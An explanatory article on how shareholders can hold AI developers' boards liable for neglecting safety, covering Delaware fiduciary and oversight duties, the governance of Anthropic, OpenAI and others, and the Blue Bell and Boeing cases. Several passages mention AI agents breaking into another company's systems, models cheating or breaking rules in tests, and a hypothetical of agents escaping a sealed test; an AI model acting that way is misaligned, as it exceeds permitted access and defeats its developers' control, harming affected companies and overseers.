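# Holding the boards of AI developers to account for safety oversight: lawsuits, arbitration and settlement

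## What directors of AI developers owe, and to whom

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models. The leading Western developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (owned by Alphabet), Meta and xAI (owned by SpaceX). Each has a board of directors that hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the company's risks. Those risks include models that help criminals, break into other companies' computers or escape their developers' control. When a board neglects such risks and harm follows, investors and public officials can try to hold the directors or the company responsible through lawsuits, state enforcement, private arbitration and, very often, a settlement. What they can win depends on the duties directors owe and to whom they owe them.

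The law of the state where a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, wherever its offices are. For most AI developers, that state is Delaware. Delaware's Court of Chancery, a business court without juries, decides many of the most important corporate disputes in the United States.

### The duties, and how far courts enforce them

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to serve the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, by reading the papers, asking questions and taking advice. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and for the company rather than for themselves. A director who knows that action is needed and deliberately does nothing breaches the duty of loyalty, even without profiting from it. This matters for safety because directors who fail to act on warnings about a dangerous product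 rarely do so for personal gain.

Courts enforce these duties leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. The judge will not ask whether the decision was wise unless the shareholder who sues can point to facts that rebut the presumption. A board that heard out its safety staff, weighed a delay and released a model anyway would ordinarily win, even if the release went badly wrong. The usual justification is that judges know less about business than directors do, and that directors who had to pay for every bad outcome would take no risks. But the rule does not protect a board that never considered the matter, because the board made no judgment to which a court could defer.

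Nearly every large Delaware company also protects its directors with an exculpation clause, a charter term that excuses them from paying damages for carelessness. The state legislature first allowed these clauses in 1986, a year after the Delaware Supreme Court, in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, held the directors of Trans Union liable for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting with no written analysis of the price. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an improper personal profit. So a shareholder who proves only that directors were grossly careless about AI safety collects no damages from them. Since 2022 companies have been able to extend the clause to senior officers, but not for claims that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, so a chief executive can still be liable for gross carelessness in those suits.

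### Whose claim it is

Suppose that a developer's AI agents break into a hospital network and the company pays $400 million in fines and compensation. An investor with 1% of the shares loses money only indirectly, because the company made the payment. The claim against the directors who ignored warnings therefore belongs to the company. Since a board will seldom sue its own members, the law lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. If the directors or their insurers then pay $100 million, the money goes to the company. The investor receives nothing directly, but still owns 1% of a company that is up to $100 million better off, less the lawyers' fees.

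A direct claim belongs to the shareholder, while a derivative claim belongs to the company. Under *Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette* (2004), Delaware courts distinguish them by who suffered the harm and who would receive the recovery. An investor who bought shares relying on a false statement about safety testing, or whom the company denied a vote that its charter promised, suffered a personal loss and keeps what the court awards. Poor oversight of safety nearly always gives rise to a derivative claim. Such claims are harder to bring because the board normally controls the company's lawsuits, and in some cases the plaintiff must also hold a minimum stake.

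### Who elects the boards

Shareholders who dislike a board can, in the textbook account, vote it out. At the leading AI developers they mostly cannot.

OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time. The Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, is part of the Foundation's board and, according to the Foundation, governs safety practices across the whole organisation. Investors in OpenAI Group therefore hold shares in a different entity from the one whose committee oversees safety.

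SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, held 85.1% of the votes before the company went public in June 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). investingLive (2026) reported that Musk keeps the power to elect and remove the Class B directors, who are named after the shares with extra votes. Fortune (2026) noted that only Class B holders can remove him from the board or as chief executive, so in practice he would have to vote for his own removal. In a letter to SpaceX, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that these rights have no expiry date and that the company planned not to have a majority of independent directors.

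Alphabet and Meta hold ordinary annual elections, but their founders have enough votes to decide them. Meta has since changed its share structure in a way meant to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reported a Chancery Court challenge to that change in the autumn of 2026. The table's vote shares and committees for both companies are from 2025.

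| Developer | Who elects the directors | State of incorporation | Board committee for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; founders' share decides the rest | Delaware | Safety and risk committee |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation appoints all | Delaware | Safety and Security Committee, at the Foundation |
| Alphabet | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes | Delaware | Audit and Compliance Committee; Alphabet agreed in 2025 to set up a separate risk and compliance committee |
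| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes | Delaware | Audit & Risk Oversight Committee |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, through Class B shares | Texas | Not confirmed |

### Anthropic in detail

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement of the five. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before the company listed on Nasdaq on November 19, describes the arrangement for investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

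The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a single Class T share. That share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors, four of seven according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share carries no right to dividends and no vote on most other matters. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would have to elect directors willing to do it.

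A second single share, Class F, belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else shareholders decide, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose, and new share issues cannot dilute it. It lapses only after their company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. According to The Legal 500, the first confidential draft of the filing did not include this share, and Anthropic added it in a later version.

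The public buys Class A shares. If every Class A holder voted against one of the three directors outside the trust's control, the director would still keep the seat, by 50.1% to 49.9%. The public's own share of the vote is below 49.9%, because the founders also hold about 240 million Class A shares each. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

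Each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If most of them cannot agree, their share follows the split among Class A holders, so the public's vote would decide the outcome. Seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, so this fallback probably matters only after one has left or abstained.

The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board oversees safety. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that the committee had two members at the time of the filing, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. According to loops in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), both hold seats that the trust fills, though loops worked out Liddell's position by elimination. If the committee failed at its job, the trustees could therefore remove both members, but the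 public could not. Anthropic also uses Nasdaq's exemption for companies controlled by one holder or group, and has put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

The trust has not always had a majority in practice. loops noted that in early October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, which left three directors from the trust and three from other shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

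An investor who thinks that Anthropic's board has neglected safety can sell the shares, propose a resolution that the founders can defeat, or write to the trustees. Only a legal claim can compel the board to act, because its outcome does not depend on shareholder votes. Meta, for example, resisted for years when activist shareholders raised child safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

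### Who can change or end the trust

If only the trustees can readily remove most of Anthropic's directors, it matters who can take away the trustees' power. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement wrote that a supermajority of shareholders could amend the trust. They defended this as a failsafe against trustees who went astray. The terms were similar in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on a paper comparing Anthropic's structure with OpenAI's. According to the paper, the main difference was that investors could terminate Anthropic's trust.

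Critics thought the failsafe could be used to disable Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* also noted that the company and groups of long-standing large shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but found the meaning of this term unclear. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, ailabwatch argued that the company's earlier charter protected the trust from changes to the charter but not necessarily from changes to the trust agreement, and thought shareholders might use the enforcement term to subvert the trust. Outsiders could not check this because the agreement was still private on October 7, 2026, according to loops. Loops found that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent, and inferred that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the unpublished agreement.

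The listing changed who holds the votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain special matters through Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledge to charity. If that reading is right, it is a more serious objection than the older one about investors, because the people who can overrule the trustees include the chief executive and the president, whose work is supposed to be supervised by a board majority that the trust chooses. thezvi also doubts that the trust is much of an AI safety body. The four trustees Lichtenberg lists come from global health, national security, central banking and physics.

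Anthropic has a reply to much of this. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it argues that the PBC form alone does not make directors directly accountable to anyone but shareholders, and that trustees without a financial interest can supply some of the missing accountability. Investors who could vote out a cautious board might well vote for faster releases, so insulating the board from them can help safety as easily as harm it. Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It says it wants the power to amend for flexibility in case circumstances change, and The Standard reported that directors would remain bound to the public purpose even if the trust's share passed to someone indifferent to that purpose. Some check on the trustees is also reasonable, because they choose their own successors and a body that nobody could ever correct would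 be a strange safeguard. But Anthropic's reply depends on outsiders trusting that founders and employees will use their power against the trust only when the trust is at fault, and nobody has yet tested that.

### What the public benefit form requires

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires a PBC's directors to balance three things: the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The statute does not specify how much weight each should get. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. This standard is close to the business judgment rule, but directors must consider more interests.

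The public benefit corporation form mainly protects directors who give up profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argued that directors of an ordinary company would have breached their duties by refusing so high an offer, even if they distrusted Musk as an owner. A public benefit charter is meant to prevent that problem. An AI developer's board could rely on such a charter to delay a profitable model. Anthropic told prospective investors to expect decisions that might hurt the value of their shares.

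The public benefit corporation form is much less useful for challenging a board that neglects safety. Directors can say that they weighed safety against competition and chose to release, and courts will usually uphold an informed, disinterested choice. Section 365 also provides that, if a director has no conflict of interest, failing to balance competing interests properly does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under an exculpation clause, which shields directors from damages, unless the charter says otherwise. In a company with such a clause, a shareholder who proves only that failure could win an order changing the board's conduct but no damages. OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule, which comes from the company's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware rather than from the statute. When they make safety and security decisions, they may consider only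 the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring.

The PBC form gives the people whom a model harms no claim. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. Section 367 allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to sue over the balancing duty, so the public cannot enforce the directors' obligation to take it into account. A hospital whose records an AI agent destroyed could still sue the developer for its own losses under ordinary liability law, but it could not sue the directors for striking the balance badly. A shareholder could, but would have a better chance of recovering money by proving that the directors breached their duty of loyalty by failing in bad faith to watch over safety at all.

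## What a court needs to see before it blames a board for poor oversight

Lawyers call a suit over this kind of failure an oversight claim, or a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a health-care company. The shareholder must show either that the directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a system that would bring the company's central risks to their attention, or that they had such a system and consciously ignored a red flag. A red flag is a warning that reached the directors and called so clearly for action that ignoring it suggests bad faith.

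Directors are liable for poor oversight only if they knew they were failing in their duty, as Zurn (2026) explained in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Even extreme carelessness is not enough. Directors who try to run a reasonable monitoring system but do it badly have met the minimum. Since directors rarely put an intention to neglect their duty in writing, judges infer their state of mind from board minutes, committee structures and the reports they received.

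Judges usually decide these claims when the defendants ask them to dismiss the case, before anyone has testified. The shareholder must allege specific facts, which the judge takes as true. The judge then asks whether so many directors face a substantial likelihood of liability that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue them. If the claim survives, the shareholder can demand evidence and go on towards a trial, but has not yet proved the claim.

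### How the duty developed

Caremark International provided health care and got much of its revenue from insurers and the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid, as Compliance Podcast Network's *Stone v. Ritter* recounts. Federal law prohibited paying doctors to refer Medicare and Medicaid patients. When breaches of that law cost the company about $250 million, shareholders sued the directors. Chancellor William Allen only had to decide whether to approve a settlement, and he thought the shareholders' case was weak. But he used his opinion to explain that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them in time. He also called a claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

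Allen's duty became law only when the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed it in a later case, *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), as McGreal (2018) notes. The bank in that case had paid $50 million in fines because its employees broke a federal law against money laundering. The Supreme Court treated bad-faith neglect of oversight as a breach of the duty of loyalty, so an exculpation clause does not protect directors who commit it. The bank's shareholders still lost. According to Strine's (2019) summary in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the board had approved compliance procedures, assigned departments to carry them out and relied on their periodic reports.

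*Marchand* was the first case in which the Supreme Court let such a claim go forward, and it shows most clearly what a board must do. Four years later, in January 2023, the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company day to day, in a case where McDonald's shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment. An officer's duty covers only that officer's own area of responsibility. The corporate lawyer Patrick Meson gives the example of a chief compliance officer, who must check that a monitoring programme works, not just certify that it exists.

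A claim against an officer belongs to the company, so shareholders who sue without first asking the board must still show that it couldn't have decided impartially whether to sue. In the second Boeing case, shareholders sued thirteen officers on the same theory they used against the directors. Once Zurn found that the directors could judge the matter impartially, the claims against the officers failed too, regardless of what the officers had done.

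### Blue Bell: no route from the plants to the board

Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. In early 2015, listeria bacteria spread from its plants into its products, and three people died. The company recalled everything it sold, laid off more than a third of its workforce and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted the existing shareholders.

Management had known of problems for years. Between 2009 and 2013, federal and state inspectors repeatedly found faults such as condensation dripping into open cartons. The company had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. Two positive results came back on January 20 and 24, 2014, but the minutes of the January 29 board meeting record no discussion of them. The only mention of food safety in the board's minutes before the recall came that September, when an executive told the directors that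 a recent sanitation audit had gone well. The board first discussed the outbreak in February 2015, two days after a first, limited recall, and left the response to management.

The trial judge dismissed the claim. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and regular inspections, and its managers briefed the board on operations. In the judge's view the shareholder was really complaining that the controls had worked badly, which is not grounds for liability. The Supreme Court disagreed. Chief Justice Leo Strine pointed out that all of this concerned what managers did, and that managers at any company will touch on operations at every board meeting. At board level, he found, the shareholder had plausibly alleged that Blue Bell had:

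- no committee responsible for food safety;
- no rule requiring managers to report food safety problems to the directors;
- no schedule for the board to consider the subject, even once or twice a year.

Food safety was "essential and mission critical" to a company that made a single food product. Strine required the board only to have tried to set up an oversight system, even if the system was poor or failed to prevent the outbreak. He found no sign that it had tried.

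### Boeing: two accidents, two results

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2021 Morgan Zurn, then a vice chancellor, let shareholders proceed against the directors on both grounds. They had plausibly alleged that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored red flags between the two crashes, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). The facts in Meson's summary closely resemble those in Blue Bell, because the board had no committee responsible for safety and received no regular safety reports. The first crash was itself a warning the board could not have missed. Zurn also noted that the board had publicly taken credit for safety monitoring it had not done, which suggested that the directors knew what they should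 have been doing. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* records that she dismissed the claims against the officers. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million and board reforms.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Boeing's factory workers had removed four bolts from the plug to repair faulty rivets, and nobody replaced the bolts, recorded their removal or inspected the work. Regulators later alleged 97 breaches of their rules at Boeing and its supplier. Three public pension funds sued, and the case came back to Zurn, by then a Supreme Court justice sitting temporarily in her old court.

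The board she examined in August 2026 worked very differently from the 2018 board. It discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Its Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with backgrounds in fields such as engineering and aviation, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Staff were supposed to tell the directors of a serious incident within 24 hours where practicable, and the audit committee received a yearly report on legal compliance.

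The pension funds therefore could not argue that Boeing had no reporting system, so they argued that the reports themselves were red flags, and filled 95 pages with them. Zurn answered that their argument would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". She then gave several reasons why the individual reports did not help the funds.

Many of the reports described ordinary manufacturing problems. Boeing had lost experienced workers during the pandemic, its main fuselage supplier was delivering defective parts, and delays forced staff to do some jobs out of order. The directors had also heard about debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts and alleged retaliation against inspectors, but the funds did not allege that any of these had led to the missing bolts.

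Boeing's record-keeping for removed parts was much closer to the cause, because a proper record might have alerted someone that the bolts were out. But the funds lacked proof of what the directors knew. The board knew the aviation regulator had opened investigations and taken formal action against Boeing, but the funds could not show that anyone had told the directors what those actions were about.

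The closest call concerned "stamping", in which workers certify that they have finished a required step. Directors received reports in 2022 and 2023 that identified false or mistaken stamping as a high-priority compliance risk. According to the 2023 report, the problem had stayed "steady" since 2021 and management's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn still saw no red flag, because management had investigated the causes, trained staff and kept reporting back. Directors can therefore avoid liability even when management fails for years to fix a legal problem, so long as its attempts are real. This is the part of the ruling most generous to directors, and a different judge might have let the stamping allegation proceed.

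| | Blue Bell, 2019 | Boeing, 2021 | Boeing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee of the board | None | None | Yes, with at least 23 meetings in two and a half years |
| Safety on the board's agenda | No regular discussion | No regular reports | Every meeting |
| What reached the directors | A favourable audit, but not the listeria tests | A fatal crash | Many reports of problems, with management's plans to fix them |
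| What they did about it | Left the response to management | Failed to act before a second crash, as alleged | Followed the plans; approved $100 million to support the troubled supplier |
| Result | Claim survived | Claims against directors survived | Claims dismissed |

The outcomes for the boards in the table depended on whether safety information had a required route to the directors and whether they did anything about what they received, not on the scale of the harm. In 2015 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against the directors of General Motors, although the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths, because GM had a system for reporting risk to its board and the shareholders were complaining that it should have been better. If a report had told Boeing's directors that workers were routinely removing door bolts without the records that regulators require, and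 that management had offered no plan, the funds would probably have had their red flag.

Boeing's directors based their defence in the second suit on the reforms the company had adopted to settle the first. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) had described the second case as a chance for the court to expand liability, on the theory that a company that reforms and then fails again deserves harsher treatment, but the result was nearly the reverse.

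### Breaking the law and taking a risk

A board may not knowingly break the law, even when doing so would be profitable. Suppose a regulation requires an inspection that costs $50 million a year, and the fine for skipping it is $5 million. Directors who knowingly skip it to save the difference are disloyal to the company. If no rule requires the inspection, directors may decide that it is not worth the money, and a court will ordinarily leave that decision alone even if an accident follows.

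The leading example of illegality for profit is Massey Energy, a coal company. Its shareholders alleged that a chief executive who dominated the board knowingly flouted mine-safety laws to cut costs, and in 2011 the Court of Chancery found the allegation strong enough to support a claim. The Boeing funds made a similar argument in 2026, alleging that the board had approved production targets that the company could not meet safely or legally. Zurn reasoned that the targets broke no law, that management had pushed them back when quality or staffing required it, and that how many aircraft to build each month was a business decision.

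Directors also have some room where the law is uncertain, and a board that acts on a contested reading of a statute is much safer than one that knowingly breaks a clear rule. Illumina, a biotechnology company, completed its purchase of a cancer-detection business while a European Commission order prohibited the deal and US regulators were challenging it. The Commission fined Illumina about €432 million, and funding the business and keeping it separate cost another $3.09 billion. Shareholders sued on the Massey theory and lost on October 30, 2026, as A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026) reports. Europe's highest court had by then decided that the Commission lacked jurisdiction, so the company had broken no valid European law. The judge also found no bad faith, because the board had taken extensive legal advice and understood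 that the order did not bind the company.

Directors are even less likely to be held liable for failing to oversee purely commercial risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim over the billions of dollars that Citigroup lost on subprime mortgages, and warned that judges who punished such mistakes would be second-guessing business decisions. In 2022 it dismissed a claim against the board of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had broken into. The judge reasoned that where no statute or regulation dictates the precautions, how much effort a company puts into stopping criminals is a matter of business risk. He added that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability for business risk alone, though he could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which one might.

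### Whether grave danger should count as more than business risk

The hard case is a product that could kill many people in a way that no specific law prohibits. Strine's opinion gives some support for treating such a danger as more than a commercial risk. He wrote that directors must monitor the company's "operational viability, legal compliance, and financial performance", which covers more than legal compliance, and he described food safety as a matter of both consumer safety and compliance. Zurn's 2026 opinion supports both views. In one passage, a red flag is a sign that the company is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". A footnote to the same discussion quotes an earlier ruling under which the risk must be an obvious legal violation.

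*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, reads the SolarWinds ruling as allowing a board to be held liable where a company depends heavily on something, the danger is widespread and voluntary industry standards call for action. That reading is optimistic, since the shareholders lost the case, but the judge did not rule it out.

Courts defer to boards on business risk partly because shareholders chose to invest and can spread their money across many companies. That reason does not extend to the people under a falling aircraft, who made no such choice. If a company's assets could not cover the damage, its shareholders do not bear the full loss from a bad decision, so a board that thinks only of their returns will accept too much danger. If oversight duties cover only compliance with legal rules, they are weakest for the newest products,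 which regulators have not yet reached.

One argument against holding boards liable for lawful but dangerous decisions is that a statute gives directors and judges a line to apply, while "safe enough" does not. Nearly every aircraft, drug or chemical plant could be safer if more were spent on it. After a disaster, a judge will see the precaution that directors declined and may forget the many others they considered. *The Yin and the Yang of Delaware Corporate Law*, by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, made this complaint even about the 2021 Boeing ruling, calling it an exercise in hindsight that was unfair to directors. A narrower legal objection is that the oversight duty exists to catch disloyalty, and directors who honestly weigh a danger and get it wrong are not disloyal. If the public wants stricter precautions, legislators can require them, and directors will then have no discretion to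 ignore them.

The second set of arguments describes current Delaware law better, but it is strongest where directors have weighed the danger. A board that knows of a threat of mass death and does nothing has exercised no judgment for a court to respect, whether or not a regulation covers the threat. A judge could use Zurn's phrase about corporate trauma to hold such a board liable without departing from *Citigroup* or *SolarWinds*. No Delaware court has done so, and a shareholder whose case involves a clear breach of law should rely on that breach first.

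### How often claims survive

Courts dismiss most oversight claims at the pleading stage. Weinberg Center's *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) counted 21 published trial-court opinions on motions to dismiss oversight claims after *Marchand*.

| Period | Opinions | Claims that survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to August 2020 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| The two years or so that followed | 12 | 1 | 8% |
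| Whole sample | 21 | 5 | 24% |

The only suit to survive in the later period was the first Boeing case. The numbers are so small that a single different ruling would have moved the early rate by 11 percentage points. The count also leaves out suits that settled before a ruling and those that lawyers investigated and dropped. Lawyers tend to drop the weak ones, so an investor who has only a headline about an accident, and no evidence yet about the board, has less than a 24% chance of bringing a suit that survives.

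Legal Dive reported that almost no oversight claims survived dismissal from 1996 until 2019, when a handful began to do so. *Oversizing Caremark* (Shiman, 2025) examined every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began and concluded that the doctrine has changed what boards do, though courts rarely impose liability.

Lawyers have kept looking for a trend since the Weinberg count. In *2024 Caremark Developments*, Weinstein, Richter and Epstein wrote that judges had grown more receptive to oversight claims over the preceding few years, but that the rulings of late 2023 and early 2024 might mark a change of course. One of these, in February 2024, dismissed a claim over the pharmacy chain Walgreens. After the second Boeing ruling, Yim, Cohen and Weiden wrote in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the court appeared to have narrowed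 liability. It is hard to tell from that case alone, because Boeing's directors had a far better record in 2026 than in 2021 and would probably have won under the law as it stood in 2019.

### The objection that paperwork is enough

Critics of the doctrine can point to the second Boeing case and argue that a board needs only to look attentive. On this view, if directors set up a committee, put safety on every agenda, receive thick reports and record that they discussed them, those records will protect them even when the process fails to protect passengers, as when the door plug came off. Law firms give boards roughly this advice. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) tells them to record their engagement with reported risks as it happens. *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, adds that a shareholder's lawyers may decide not to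 sue once they have seen a well-documented board process.

Paperwork alone has already failed as a defense in court. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside audits and government inspections, but Strine held that none of them showed any effort by the board. Asking for frank reports can protect a board, but it also carries a risk. Once directors learn from a report that the company is breaking a safety law, they can no longer plead ignorance, and if they do nothing, that report becomes the best evidence against them. Zurn's refusal to treat every report as a red flag matters because directors who feared that each one would be used against them would ask for fewer.

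A better test is hard to design. If judges asked whether oversight had worked, they would have to decide questions such as how an aircraft factory should control its bolts, and directors would be liable for accidents they had honestly tried to prevent. If judges asked only whether a committee existed, a sham committee would pass. The present test falls between these two, since a shareholder can still win by showing that directors received a plain warning and ignored it.

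This answers the charge that sham oversight is enough, but it does not fully answer the critics. Boeing's directors knew for about two years that stamping violations persisted despite everything management had tried, and the law did not require them to try something stronger, such as halting a production line until violations fell. There is also no good evidence on whether boards that follow the doctrine run safer companies. Boeing's safety committee was real and met often, but it learned about the missing bolts only after the aircraft had landed.

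## Applying the oversight test to AI safety failures

No court had been reported by early December 2026 to have ruled on a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, found no such ruling in Delaware as of May. Lawyers at Akerman, in Law360's *Operational AI Washing*, found no final ruling as of June. Anyone applying the test to an AI developer therefore has to reason from oversight cases about ice cream, aircraft and hacked software.

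### Whether safety is central to the business

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI models nearly as heavily as Blue Bell depended on ice cream, and a safety failure can stop work on the next model. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed the training of its most advanced models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both companies' charters also commit them to developing AI for humanity's benefit. Their directors would therefore find it awkward to argue in court that safety is peripheral to the business.

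Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their directors have more room to defend themselves. But Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about AI systems that rewrite their own code and training, argues that a diversified company is more exposed than one with a single product. If ten products run on the same self-modifying system, a failure in that system spreads to all ten. The post concedes that the Blue Bell case involved physical danger and established regulation, and that Delaware courts have not automatically extended its reasoning to software.

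Directors would also cite the SolarWinds ruling, which treated protection against hackers as a business risk. But criminals attacked SolarWinds, whereas a developer whose own agents do the hacking has caused the harm with something it built and chose to run. That puts the developer closer to an aircraft maker than to a hacked software firm. No judge has considered that distinction yet.

### Whether the right information had a route to the board

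Most leading developers have a board committee responsible for safety, so a shareholder will rarely be able to allege that no oversight system existed. A more promising question is what managers were required to report to the committee. A committee might review every model before release but hear nothing about what models do during training and internal tests.

Under Anthropic's written policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the assessment only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' AI already creates. Directors may lawfully delegate the remaining decisions, but a shareholder would want to know whether the directors at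 least heard about them, particularly any that safety staff had opposed.

Some AI systems may also make reporting harder. The Stanford post points out that if a system can change itself without leaving permanent logs, managers cannot reconstruct what it did and have nothing to report. The post treats leaving out logging or human approval to save money as a deliberate choice, and so as possible evidence of bad faith. That inference is weak by itself, because deciding how much to spend on monitoring is an ordinary business decision. It is much stronger if the directors approved a design without asking for controls after being warned that it would make the system impossible to supervise. The post accepts that a shareholder would need evidence of that kind.

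### Which warnings would count

Developers' own tests regularly find models that cheat or break rules. A board that receives those results with a plan to fix the problem is in much the same position as Boeing's directors in the 2026 case, and few of the reports would count as red flags. A more specific warning could count. Suppose directors read in a report that agents had twice reached the internet from a sealed test, that engineers did not know how, and that testing was continuing. If the directors asked no questions, they would have serious difficulty defending their oversight.

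Ignorance usually protects directors, even when their lawyers are to blame for it. The Stanford post compares a board that nobody told about its company's duties under California's AI law with a board that knew about them and ignored them. Both boards governed badly, but only the one that knew acted in bad faith.

### Which law the company broke

Until recently almost no statute told a developer how to test or contain a model, so directors could describe nearly any safety decision as a business judgment. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first US law to regulate developers of the most advanced models. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act singles out models with "systemic risk", which it presumes from the amount of computation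 used in training (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

| | Main developers covered | Main safety duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
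| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027; fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Those that sell general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | In force; EU regulators have had power to fine since August 2, 2026 |

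SB 53 lets each developer write most of its own rules, but it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a framework says that engineers will stop any test from which an agent escapes, and they let such a test continue, the company has broken state law as well as its own policy. A fine of $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue, but for an oversight claim, the fine matters less than the existence of a rule that directors may not knowingly let the company break.

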